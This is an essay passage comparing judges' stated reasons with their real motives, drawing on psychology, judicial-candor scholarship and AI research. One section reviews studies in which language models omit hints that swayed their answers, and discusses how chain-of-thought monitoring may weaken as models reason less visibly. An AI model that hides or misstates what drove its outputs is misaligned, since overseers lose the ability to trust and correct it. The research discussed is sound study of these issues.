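The best evidence that people can report what influenced their decisions comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two movies. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterward, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature. Morris and colleagues estimated the true weights from the choices and, for each participant, correlated them with the reported weights across the nine features. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies.

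About half the participants in the home studies had used a single feature, which is easy to report. But excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and none guessed above 0.80.

Morris and colleagues tested whether participants were just inferring their reasons as an outsider would. They showed each participant's choices to another person, whom they paid for accuracy. These observers were less accurate than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this comparison as the test of real self-knowledge, and the participants passed it. Participants were much less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

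The studies differ in what people had to report. The features of the homes were listed in a table, and participants knew they were supposed to weigh them and were told to pay attention to how they chose. Shoppers, by contrast, don't intend to weigh the position of stockings. In a court case, the dates in the file are like the features in the table, while the landlord's sneer is more like the position of the stockings. So a judge may be quite good at reporting how much weight she gave the deadline compared with the quality of the landlord's list, yet miss the effect of his sneer altogether. Morris and colleagues warn that people may also be motivated not to know about their social biases, which the study of homes did not test.

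### Hints that models leave out

Researchers usually test language models by planting a hint in an exam question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, made it widely known that models can leave out what influenced their answers. In one test, Turpin's team gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then leaned toward (A) on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. The team reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

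Later models write a long chain of thought before answering, which gives them more room to mention a hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using hints such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those rates were much higher than in 2023, but most of the chains still left out the hint that had changed the answer. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

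Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain which omits a hint may only be incomplete. A model calculates with many numbers at once, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of the calculation out. They repeated the usual test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then took chains that had omitted the hint and replaced their text with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the chain had helped to produce it even though it left out the hint.

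An opinion by one of General Vuković's judges could be incomplete in the same way, if it took both her dislike of him and her argument about the precedent to produce her ruling. Similarly, if shoppers who came to the right-hand stockings last really saw them as sheerer, then "they looked sheerer" was a true but incomplete answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question 128 times. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen runs, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in the formatting, extra runs made little difference. They take the 90% result as a sign that many failures to mention a hint are due to incompleteness. But if the chance of a mention is *p* on every run, the chance of at least one mention in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which for sixteen runs reaches 90% when *p* is only about 13%. In the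 invented deposit case, where 3% of opinions mention the lost job, a batch of sixteen would include at least one mention 39% of the time, which might help a researcher but not a landlord, who gets only one opinion.

A chain of thought that omits some of what caused a model's answer can still be a useful research tool. Such an omission is harder to defend in a judicial opinion, because the losing side has grounds for complaint if the omitted factor was improper and changed the result, even if the rest of the opinion is accurate.

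### Why written reasoning may become less informative

Companies also read chains of thought to catch models misbehaving, so they have studied monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehavior from the chain. This is related to faithfulness but distinct from it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), for example, measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. An opinion that argues clearly from the deadline to the award would pass both tests even if the lost job had changed the decision.

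A model's chain of thought is still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. This advantage may shrink. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

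*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined two indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor through its chain of thought: how well it solves problems without writing out any reasoning, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that had learned to predict text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Further training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

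For an AI judge, this means better rulings might come with less informative reasons. A model that can decide the deposit case without writing anything depends less on its chain of thought, so the chain is more likely to play no part in the ruling. Rewarding good opinions could make this worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training final answers to look good can also influence the reasoning that precedes them. If a company rewarded a model for opinions that lawyers admire, its chains of thought might start to read like those opinions too.

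Training can also make chains of thought easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for chains that were informative about their outputs. This improved monitorability in all three models whose chains earlier training had made less useful. However, a chain can predict the answer perfectly without naming its cause. A reader who sees "The landlord was late, so the tenant wins" can predict the model's ruling, whether or not the lost job caused it.

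### Rerunning a model and questioning a judge

The American judges in the war crimes appeal did badly on the test that researchers use on models. Which general they were given appeared to change many of their decisions, yet only one of the 32 judges mentioned his remorse. Liu and Li's experiments with Chinese judges likewise suggest that legal techniques can disguise a biased result. But one in 32 isn't comparable to Claude's 25%. A professor's opinion is reasonable evidence about an exam question, so mentioning it does little to discredit a model's answer, whereas a judge who wrote that she found the defendant hateful would risk being reversed.

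GPT-4o's rulings in the same appeal don't help with the comparison either. The general's character had no visible effect on them, so its opinions had no such influence to disclose. A fair test would need an irrelevant detail that influences both judges and models. The order of the two sides' arguments might be one, since reversing it changed some of the models' rulings in Suttle and Lillis's trials. It's unlikely that any of those models gave the order as a reason, or that a judge would.

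Models are much easier to test than judges. In the invented deposit case, 1,000 runs of each version give the 15-point gap a margin of error of about four points. With sixteen judges for each version, roughly as many as in the American war crimes experiment, the margin would be about 34 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. A judge given the same file twice would also probably remember her first ruling, so a landlord who suspects he lost because of his manners can't find out what influenced his own judge's decision.

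If a model had decided the litigant's case, he could ask for the same file to be run through it a few hundred more times with the sneer removed. This test would work only if the court had kept the exact model and instructions, and it would cover only the factors that somebody thought to change. Researchers can also look inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava used a technique that translates a model's intermediate computations into words to trace ideas connected with a hint that its chain of thought never mentions. Such a trace doesn't prove that the idea decided the answer, but there is no comparable way to inspect what a judge was thinking when she ruled.

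On an appeals panel, colleagues who share a judge's training might ask why she is reading a precedent narrowly when she read a similar one broadly last year. They know from experience what tempts judges, and she may remember things that never reached the page, as Judge Newsom remembered the photographs of the trampoline. Her memory is still open to the errors that Nisbett and Wilson described, and colleagues with the same background may have the same blind spots. Most trial judges sit alone, so no colleague questions them before they rule. People can question a model too, but some models give way when a user argues back, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in Suttle and Lillis's trials. Such a model's answers may reflect the pressure of the question more than the original decision.

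## Judicial candor and the sincerity of stated reasons

A judge can be honest about her reasons even if she can't identify what led her to her decision. Judicial candor is a judge's openness in an opinion about the grounds for the decision. Most writers on the subject agree that a judge should be honest about her reasons, but they disagree about how much she has to disclose and whether she may ever give a reason she doesn't believe.

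### Four duties under one name

People who call for candor may mean any of four duties. A duty of honesty forbids a judge to write what she thinks is false. A duty of belief forbids her to give any reason she doesn't herself accept. This rules out more, because a judge who signs an argument she has never checked isn't exactly lying, but she doesn't believe it either. A duty of disclosure requires her to state every reason that she knows mattered to her. A duty of causal accuracy requires her to report what actually produced the decision, whether she knows it or not.

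*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) defines a sincere speaker as one who intends to say what she says and believes it. A sincere speaker can still mislead. Schwartzman retells an old story in which Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors rowed up and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them. He believed his answer, but it misled them, and they went on looking.

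Suppose the judge who ruled against the landlord because he sneered began with a hunch that the tenant should win, then found the missed deadline and was convinced by it. She believes every sentence of her opinion and thinks the deadline is enough to justify the award, so she has met the duties of honesty and belief. She has arguably met the duty of disclosure too, since she left out nothing she knew had influenced her. She has failed only in causal accuracy. Schwartzman allows that a speaker can be sincere even if she is mistaken about what she really believes, so a mistake about what moved her would hardly make her insincere.

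Her opinion may contain no false sentences. "The tenant wins because the list was late" is true if it states the justification for the award rather than how she reached it. But she would have written a false sentence if she had added that the landlord's behavior in court played no part in her decision.

### Why judges should believe their reasons

In a 1987 article, *In Defense of Judicial Candor*, the law professor David Shapiro argued for candor on largely practical grounds. He wrote that people have an interest in not being lied to, especially by officials who can use force against them, and that judges who must be open about their reasons have less room to abuse their power. Under his modest standard, a judge fails in candor by writing or supporting a statement he doesn't believe, or by leaving something out in order to mislead.

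Schwartzman thinks the practical benefits can't be the whole explanation, because people ordinarily think lying is wrong even when it would do some good. The state enforces court orders, often against people who never chose to be in court, so he argues that a court owes those people a reason they could in principle understand and accept, and must publish it so that they can examine it. A judge must therefore give at least one reason she thinks sufficient, and must not present as her own any reason she thinks insufficient. She may disclose more than that, but has no duty to.

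Litigants seem to want reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington once promised an immediate decision to parties who would do without an opinion. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, reported that no litigant had accepted the offer in nearly five years. But this doesn't show that litigants care whether the judge believes the reasons. The philosopher Martin Golding argued, much as Wasserstrom did about hunches, that a judge's insincerity, though unfortunate, doesn't affect whether a decision is justified.

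Schwartzman replies, first, that a judge is more likely to give a good reason if she believes it. That is probably true, but a reader who can check the deadline against the statute can assess the reason without knowing whether the judge believed it. His better reply is that insincere reasons protect the real grounds from criticism. If a judge cites the deadline while knowing that she is punishing the landlord for sneering, she will look for another ground even if the landlord proves that she miscounted the days.

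Causes the judge hasn't noticed escape scrutiny just as well as those she hides. If the point of sincerity is to expose the real grounds to scrutiny, the argument supports requiring judges to identify what actually caused their decisions as strongly as it supports requiring them to state what they believe, and few judges could promise the former. Sincerity still makes some difference. A judge who thinks the deadline decided the case has to reconsider when someone shows her that she miscounted, but not if she cited the deadline without relying on it.

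### Arguments for saying less

Scott Idleman argued in 1995 that judges have to weigh candor against other things courts need. As Schwartzman reports the argument, full candor can strain relations among judges, make the law less clear, and prevent the unanimous opinions that help courts keep public support. Martin Shapiro was blunter: "Lying is the nature of the judicial activity." *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (Cohen 2010) examines when legal decision makers may lie.

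The realists had urged judges to recognize and disclose their motives. Altman (1990), in *Beyond Candor*, answered that judges who overestimate how tightly rules bind them are more restrained as a result, so too much introspection could make their decisions worse. He was defending self-deception, not lying, and thought judges should still give what they believe are their actual reasons. Heriot (1991), in *Way Beyond Candor*, asked whether this theory leads to its own rejection. One obvious problem is that a judge who reads Altman and agrees with him can no longer innocently overestimate how tightly rules bind her, as he wants her to.

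Schwartzman's main answer to Idleman is that nobody has produced evidence for these harms. The Supreme Court was unanimous in *Brown v. Board of Education*, but Southern states still resisted massively. It was sharply divided in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, but studies in the following years found no lasting loss of public confidence. Neither case proves much, since nobody knows what would have happened if the justices had split in *Brown* or agreed in *Bush*. But people who want permission to deceive the public ought to have better evidence. Iuliano (2018), in *The Supreme Court's Noble Lie*, objects on grounds that don't depend on this evidence, arguing that the justices tell the public a "noble lie" to build their legitimacy and that this strategy is incompatible with the American constitutional system even if the motive is good.

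### A minimum and an ideal

Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, thinks earlier writers failed to separate the minimum standard of candor that any decent judge meets from an ideal that even the best judges often miss. To meet the minimum, a judge writing for herself must make only arguments she believes to be valid, must not deliberately mislead her readers, and must conscientiously try to help readers who know the law understand how she could think her reasons were adequate.

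That last requirement is modest, but Fallon thinks Supreme Court justices have sometimes fallen short of it. In 1989, Justice Byron White cast the deciding vote on whether Congress could expose states to lawsuits in federal court. He wrote that he agreed with a colleague's conclusion but not with "much of his reasoning", and he never explained his own.

Fallon's ideal is much more demanding. An ideally candid judge asks searching questions and sets out her whole chain of reasoning, including any moral or policy views that influenced it. Fallon's minimum includes the duties of honesty and belief but leaves most of the duty of disclosure to the ideal. Even this minimum requires a judge to state a policy judgment if she thinks her legal reasons would be inadequate without it, because readers will otherwise assume that she thought those reasons were enough.

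The exception oddly places a heavier duty on judges who understand themselves better. In the appeals Llewellyn described, accepted canons support both sides. A judge who chose a side on policy grounds has to say so if she realizes it, but not if she felt that the law had left her no alternative.

Even ideal candor doesn't require a causally accurate account of the decision. Fallon says a judge need not disclose that she briefly thought one of the parties was obnoxious, as long as she dismissed the thought as irrelevant and is satisfied that it didn't influence her. This relies heavily on her own sense of what influenced her, which could be mistaken, as it was for the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

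### Compromise, mercy and unnoticed bias

Judges who sit together often have to write or join opinions they only partly agree with. In *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 sex discrimination case, Justice William Brennan thought courts should scrutinize laws that classify people by sex as strictly as laws that classify them by race. He couldn't get five votes for that, so he wrote a majority opinion with a weaker test. Fallon finds no breach of the duty of candor, because Brennan presumably did believe that courts should apply a test at least as strict as the one in his opinion.

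Fallon's defense of another part of the opinion is less convincing. Brennan wrote that earlier cases had established his test, although none of them had stated it. Fallon says informed readers know judges describe precedents this way. That may be true, but many litigants aren't informed readers, and the same defense would excuse much of what the realists complained about.

Fallon and Schwartzman disagree about whether judges may join an opinion that includes reasoning they reject. Suppose three appeal judges agree that the tenant wins because the landlord's list was late. The judge who writes the opinion adds that the list was also too vague, and her two colleagues disagree. Schwartzman says they must get the passage removed or refuse to join that part. Fallon would let them join because they believe the missed deadline is enough to decide the case. Schwartzman's rule seems better if later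 courts will treat the passage as law, because a landlord whose list was on time could then lose on a ground that only one of the three judges believed.

Historical evidence indicates that Justice Stanley Reed joined *Brown* only to make the Court unanimous and still thought the decision was wrong. That violates both Fallon's minimum and Schwartzman's rule. Fallon is inclined to excuse Reed, because *Brown* would have become law without his vote and a dissent would have been harmful.

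A merciful judge can break the duty of belief without writing anything false. Imagine that the judge pities the landlord who sent his list late because he was unconscious in a hospital, but thinks the statute allows no excuse. She dismisses the tenant's claim because the form gives the wrong address, a mistake she would normally let a tenant correct. The address really is wrong. She just doesn't believe that this is a good enough reason to dismiss the claim, and the tenant never gets to argue about the hospital. (Jerome Frank's judge, who found the facts against a rich litigant on purpose, broke the duty of honesty as well.)

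David Shapiro and Fallon would allow a judge to rely on bad arguments to prevent a very grave injustice, though Fallon would allow it only if there were no other way. Fallon's real examples are criminal appeals by Black defendants in the era of segregation. State courts refused to consider some of these defendants' constitutional claims, citing procedural grounds that would normally prevent the Supreme Court from reviewing a case. The Court sometimes stretched its rules and heard the cases anyway. Henry Hart, a leading scholar of the federal courts, said of one such decision that "sometimes, you just have to do the right thing." A lost deposit is far less serious, and the judge could argue openly for a hospital exception, or apply the statute and write that the legislature ought to change it.

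A judge who is unaware of her bias breaks neither Fallon's minimum nor Schwartzman's rule. Fallon points out that many judges couldn't disclose their motivated reasoning if they tried, which is a sound reason not to blame her. But if the experiments on sympathy are any guide, she is probably more common than the judge who lies, and her sincerity doesn't help the landlord who lost because he sneered. The most anyone can ask is that she try to catch the bias, for example by imagining the same file with a polite landlord before she signs. This would probably often fail, because people are bad at noticing such influences.

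### Signing what someone else wrote

Re observes that people expect the court that decides a case to justify the decision itself, even when a lawyer or commentator could. Yet judges already rely on clerks for what Re calls ratified rationalizations. These two facts are compatible if a judge who signs an opinion is asserting what it says. Schwartzman's definition of sincerity requires the judge to believe the words but doesn't mention who wrote them.

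To believe an argument, rather than just trust that it is probably fine, a judge has to read it, follow it and be able to defend it. She can reasonably take a clerk's word for what an old case says, but not for whether the argument works. Colin Birss easily met this standard, since he recognized ChatGPT's paragraph as what he had been about to write. The two federal judges whose staff used AI to draft faulty orders fell short of it, perhaps without lying to anyone, because their orders stated facts and law that nobody had properly checked.

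Fallon imagines a judge who decides cases without reading the briefs, tells her clerks to develop a legal rationale, and takes no further part in the opinions that appear under her name. In his view, she breaks a legal duty to decide based on the law and the facts, even if there is no penalty for breaking it. His view applies equally if a language model does the clerks' work.

It is harder to say whether a judge can sincerely adopt reasons she didn't have when she decided who should win. Schwartzman holds that a judge must have sufficient reasons for a decision, even if she keeps them to herself. A judge who finds her reasons late may still meet this requirement, because a ruling has no force until she issues it, and by then the draft may have persuaded her. Her sincerity depends on whether the draft could have failed to persuade her. If she would have signed any competent draft that reached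 her result, it is doubtful that she really believes the reasons in this one.

Re also foresees courts using AI to add explanations to rulings that now come without any, such as one-line denials of appeals, and warns that these explanations might be unrelated to the actual basis for the ruling. Under Fallon's theory, the duty of candor applies when judges give reasons or have a legal duty to give them. A court that denies an appeal without explanation therefore doesn't necessarily breach the duty, but it probably does if it attaches an automatic explanation that no judge has read.

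### Whether a model can be sincere

Under Schwartzman's definition, a statement can be neither sincere nor insincere. A person who mixes up two names says something she doesn't believe, but she isn't insincere, because she didn't intend to say it. If language models have no beliefs or intentions, everything they write belongs in this category. A model's draft could then become a sincere opinion only when a person who believes it signs it. A model that ruled alone could never meet Schwartzman's condition that judges believe the reasons they give, however good those reasons were.

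On a different view, sincerity requires only that what someone does be consistent with what she says. Nobody can observe a judge's beliefs directly, so people infer that she believes in the deadline when she applies it to landlords she likes and accepts its awkward results. If a model applies its stated rule across hundreds of files, and affirms the rule when asked about it in another setting, then on this view it is sincere in the only sense that matters. *Corporate Sincerity* (2025) discusses a similar question about companies that ask to be exempt from a general obligation because of their commitments, and holds that such a claim is justified only if it is sincere. A company has no mind of its own in the ordinary sense, so anyone testing its sincerity presumably has to look at its conduct.

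Consistent rulings aren't enough to show sincerity, though. The judge who privately disagrees with the higher court's reading of the thirty days, but follows it and calls it plainly correct, could rule consistently for her whole career and be insincere every time. Her private conversations would reveal this. A fair test of a model would have to include the counterpart of those conversations, such as its chain of thought and its answers when it isn't playing a judge. If a model calls a reading weak in its chain of thought but plainly correct in its opinion, people would call the same mismatch insincerity in a judge, whatever the truth about machine minds.

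A model that argues for the landlord on request, and then for the tenant, is no more insincere than a lawyer writing a brief, because everyone knows it is arguing a side. A model told to write an opinion for a result someone else has chosen is also arguing a side, but readers of the opinion won't know it.

Even if a model passed every test of consistency, its stated reasons might not be faithful. It could state the deadline rule, apply it everywhere and affirm it when asked, and the tenant's lost job could still influence its decision in a close case about what the rule requires. The model would then be like the sincere judge with an unnoticed bias.

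Which view of sincerity is better depends partly on what people want from it. If they want a stated rule that they can criticize and hold the decision-maker to, consistency is mostly enough. Schwartzman also wants the court to show respect for the losing side by answering it with reasons the judge accepts. If a model has no beliefs, it can't do this, however consistent it is. A human judge could do it by reading the landlord's arguments herself and refusing to sign the draft until she believed its answer to them.

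## Writing as a check on the decision

A judge who signs only opinions she believes may settle on a result and then find that she can't write an opinion for it that she believes. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write". If she changes the result because the argument fails, her search for reasons has altered the decision, which is the opposite of rationalization. Judges agree that this happens, but it is much harder to establish how often.

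### What judges report

Roger Traynor, a justice of California's highest court, wrote in 1957 that he knew no better test of a solution than putting it in writing, which he called "thinking at its hardest" (quoted in Re). Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge in Washington, wrote in 1995 that it is "not so unusual" for a judge to change the planned rationale or result partway through because the judge can't justify the original in writing. Oldfather collects similar testimony. Alvin Rubin, another appeals judge, thought most judges had experienced this. Richard Posner observed that reasoning that seemed sound in the head can look "half-baked" on paper, because a writer who rereads his argument starts to wonder how an audience would react. After thirty years as an appeals judge, Posner (2013) still held that nobody can separate opinion writing from decision making.

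Wald's remark covers both changes to the rationale and changes to the result. A judge who changes the rationale but keeps the result is still looking for support for a hunch, as Hutcheson did. Only a changed result counts against the charge of rationalization, and Oldfather thinks that writing changes the rationale more often than the result. Much of this testimony could therefore be accurate and still fit the realist account. Judges are also more likely to remember a draft that failed than a weak one that went through.

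Suppose the judge pities the landlord who sent his list late because he was unconscious in a hospital, and decides that he can keep the money for the floor. While she is only thinking about it, "he couldn't help it" seems like enough. When she writes the opinion, she has to identify the words in the statute that excuse him, and the only excuse it mentions is that the tenant left no forwarding address. Suppose a higher court also once refused to excuse a landlord who was at sea, and the tenant's lawyer has cited that ruling. The opinion then has to explain why being unconscious in a hospital is different. If the judge sits on a panel, a colleague may point out that her explanation would also excuse a landlord on vacation, and may threaten to say so in a dissent. She may have good answers to all of this, but if she doesn't, she has learned that her decision is weaker than it felt.

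Some Chinese judges seem to agree that writing exposes gaps. China Justice Observer reports that they write as little as possible, because a longer judgment makes it easier for the parties and the appeal court to find mistakes. American judges often write little too, but because they have so many cases, and they lose the chance to catch mistakes through writing when they don't write up a decision at all. Oldfather notes that the federal appeals courts received more than fifteen times as many cases in 2003 as in 1960, and that they coped partly by giving many cases a shorter opinion or none.

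### Changed votes at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court's internal papers provide evidence beyond testimony. The justices vote in a private conference soon after they hear a case, but those votes aren't final until the Court announces its decision, often months later. In between, one justice drafts an opinion and the others respond to it. Scholars can compare the conference votes with the final votes to see who switched.

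Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996), in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, studied these switches from 1969 to 1985, when Warren Burger was chief justice. They treat the justices as strategic actors and propose several causes, including policy goals, uncertainty about the issues, the chief justice's interest in protecting his own powers, and other institutional pressures. Only uncertainty looks much like an opinion that won't write. A chief justice who votes with the majority chooses who will write for it, and a colleague complained that Burger often voted that way at conference to get the choice and then ended up in dissent. If so, those switches had nothing to do with a failed draft.

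The justices of the 1930s switched for another reason. According to *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016), they often changed their positions in major cases between the conference and the final vote, and the Court was unanimous comparatively often even in its most turbulent terms. The article attributes this to justices who had served on earlier Courts and had absorbed a norm that the losers at conference should go along with the majority. A justice who followed that norm would switch however well the opinion was written.

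A high rate of switching is therefore poor evidence that writing corrects mistakes. It helps to know who switched and in which direction. A justice who gives way moves toward the majority, and one who bargains trades his vote for something, such as a change in the wording. A justice whose draft has failed moves away from the majority he was writing for.

Justice Anthony Kennedy changed his vote after drafting the opinion in *Lee v. Weisman*. A public middle school in Providence, Rhode Island, had invited a rabbi to say prayers at its 1989 graduation, and a student's family sued. The lower courts ruled for the family. In November 1991, the justices voted five to four to reverse and allow such prayers, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist assigned the opinion to Kennedy. The following March, Kennedy told Justice Harry Blackmun in a note, now among Blackmun's papers, that his draft opinion to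 reverse looked quite wrong to him and that he had rewritten it in favor of the student. His switch changed the outcome, and in June the Court ruled five to four that the prayers were unconstitutional. Kennedy's majority opinion stressed the pressure that the ceremony put on teenagers to take part in a religious exercise.

In 2005, Kennedy said that a judge whose reasons fail must go back and start again, as he had done himself. Strategy is a poor explanation for his switch, since he would have written for the majority either way. It is less certain that writing caused it. He had four months to change his mind and might have done so without drafting anything. His note also records a feeling about the draft rather than a flaw in it, so a realist could say that one hunch had replaced another.

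### Verdict first or reasons first

Experiments can separate writing from bargaining, because the judges have no colleagues to please. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu 2016) reports several experiments with judges attending classes at a judicial college in Zhejiang, China. One used a case in which a poor man on a motorcycle hit another man while rushing his wife to the hospital after her waters had broken. The victim spent 56 days in the hospital, and the law required full compensation for his lost income, which was more than the motorcyclist could easily afford.

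The judges in this experiment all gave a verdict and wrote reasons, and differed only in which they did first. Of the 44 who gave the verdict first, 32% ordered full compensation, compared with 65% of the 37 who had to finish their reasons before they could open the verdict page. With so few judges, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percentage points. The judges who decided first were also more confident that they were right (69%, compared with 56%), and Liu suspects that they had convinced themselves.

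This result makes the charge that judges decide before writing their reasons more serious than it looked. The experienced judge in the deposit case did no harm by writing her reasons after deciding, but in the motorcycle case the order of writing and deciding alone seems to have changed about a third of the verdicts.

The reasons-first verdicts followed the rule more closely, but it is debatable whether that made them better, because some people think a judge should soften the rule for a man in that position. Katz and Zamir (2025) point out in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that helping judges resist bias and making them follow formal rules are separate effects, and that earlier research on reason-giving had looked at bias.

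Liu's second set of experiments, with 145 judges, tested bias directly. The judges read a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them to get her money back and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether to acquit her on grounds of legitimate self-defense or convict her of manslaughter for excessive self-defense. Half the judges also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, for which she would face a separate trial. Some judges decided immediately, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait at least a minute before deciding.

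| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, no bribe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait a minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

The bribe had much less influence on judges who wrote or waited. Liu then checked whether these procedures also make judges ignore legally relevant facts. In a theft case, half the judges read that the defendant had recently been released from prison for another theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. That fact added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures.

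The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. With about 24 judges in each cell, the reduction from writing was only marginally significant, and the reduction from waiting fell just short of marginal significance. The pattern is less clear for convictions than for sentences. The bribe raised the conviction rate by 15 points when judges decided immediately and by 14 points when they waited, but there was no gap when they wrote first. None of these gaps is distinguishable from chance.

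Writing may also not have been what helped. The waiting judges wrote nothing, and they gave almost the same sentences as the judges who wrote. In other experiments, Liu made judges' decisions less impulsive by putting the lawyers' arguments in more technical language, or by first asking a hard question about a legal definition that had no bearing on the case. Since an irrelevant question can't reveal a gap in an argument, much of the benefit may come from slowing down and getting into a legal frame of mind. The thought of an audience, which Posner considered important, made no visible difference when Liu told judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, though that is a mild sort of audience.

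In the robbery case, Liu asked the judges to write down what might justify each of the two verdicts. That is a good exercise, but judges don't write opinions that way. A judge who drafts for one side gets much less practice at considering the other side.

Still, the results are encouraging because they concern a bias that judges seldom notice. When Liu asked the judges how often their feelings about litigants influenced their decisions, 73% of those who answered said never or only in extreme circumstances. A procedure that works without requiring judges to detect their own bias is much more useful than advice to be careful.

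### Judgments that suffer from explanation

Oldfather warns that writing can also make a decision worse. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler found that people who have to put a judgment into words focus on what is easy to describe and neglect the rest, an effect he calls verbal overshadowing. People who describe a face mention its features more than the relations between them, and they then recognize faces less well. Talking through a problem helps when the solution is a series of logical steps, but it hurts when the solution depends on a sudden insight. People who had to describe their thinking solved fewer insight puzzles, such as how a prisoner could escape from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs. The solution is to unravel the rope lengthwise and tie the two parts together.

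The most worrying result for judges concerns analogies. Winston Sieck and colleagues asked people how closely pairs of stories resembled each other. Those who had to justify their answers in writing relied more on surface similarities, which made them worse at telling good analogies from bad ones. A judge who asks whether *Snell* covers the house painter is comparing two stories. She can easily write that both contractors made a statement in an insurance application and then did something inconsistent with it. She would find it harder to explain whether a limit on height works the same way as a description of one's trade, so she may give that question less weight than it deserves.

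Oldfather expects writing to do damage mainly in rulings that depend on many facts at once, such as a trial judge's ruling on whether a piece of evidence would prejudice a jury more than it would help. The judge gives reasons that come easily to mind and sound plausible. If they aren't her real reasons, the opinion misleads later courts, and if she starts to rely on them, the decision itself gets worse. Her reliance on them would also make the opinion more faithful, because the reasons she wrote would have become a cause of the ruling.

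It is uncertain how much of this applies to courts, and Oldfather calls the research on writing exceptionally thin. Most of the experiments involved speech, whereas a writer can reread her text and notice what she left out. The experiments also used problems with known answers, while disputed questions of law often have no answer that everyone accepts. Oldfather also predicted that writing would make judges overconfident in the decisions it distorted. In Liu's robbery case, writing before deciding lowered the judges' confidence from 72% to 64%, though those judges had just written arguments for both sides. For the most fact-bound rulings, Oldfather suggests that judges list what they took into account without trying to explain exactly how they balanced it.

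### Most results will write

Realists reply that a competent lawyer can write an opinion for almost any result a judge is likely to want. In *Lee v. Weisman*, for example, Kennedy couldn't write an opinion for one result to his own satisfaction, but Justice Antonin Scalia defended that result in a forceful dissent for four justices. Such opinions can draw on Llewellyn's paired canons and on the many methods he considered correct for treating a precedent. Liu and Li's experiments suggest that a judge whose first argument fails can often try another.

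If that is right, a draft fails only when the law gives the judge almost nothing to work with. The judge who pitied the landlord in the hospital might get stuck. The judge who ruled against a landlord for sneering would not, because that landlord really had missed the deadline, so the opinion against him is easy to write. Writing can expose a hunch that has no legal support, but it will usually not expose a bias when a respectable argument supports the same result. In terms of the four charges, it protects quality much better than it protects against hidden causes. Oldfather adds that an unprincipled decision may even be easier to hide in a written opinion than in an oral judgment of the kind English judges traditionally give, because a writer has more control over the text.

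The war crimes appeal is weaker evidence for the realists here than it might seem. As Liu points out, Spamann and Klöhn had the judges write their reasons after they voted, when they could no longer change their votes. The experiment therefore measured how judges justify a decision, not whether writing can change it. The three American judges whose reasons contradicted their votes may even have changed their minds as they wrote.

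The realists also overlook that writing can help even when a judge has no trouble justifying her verdict. In Liu's robbery case, both verdicts were easy to defend, and Chinese judges had decided similar cases both ways, so no judge had to abandon an opinion because she couldn't justify it. The bribe's influence still shrank, apparently because the judges had spent longer on the case before committing themselves. This benefit doesn't depend on the law being clear, but the judge must do the thinking before she decides.

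### When a machine writes the draft

When a clerk writes the draft, the judge decides the case but the clerk struggles with the argument. Oldfather doubts that editing a clerk's draft disciplines a judge's thinking as much as writing one. A further experiment in Liu's 2018 article tested a similar arrangement, in which judges delegated the writing of reasons. Delegation lost the benefit of writing and also reinforced the judges' biases.

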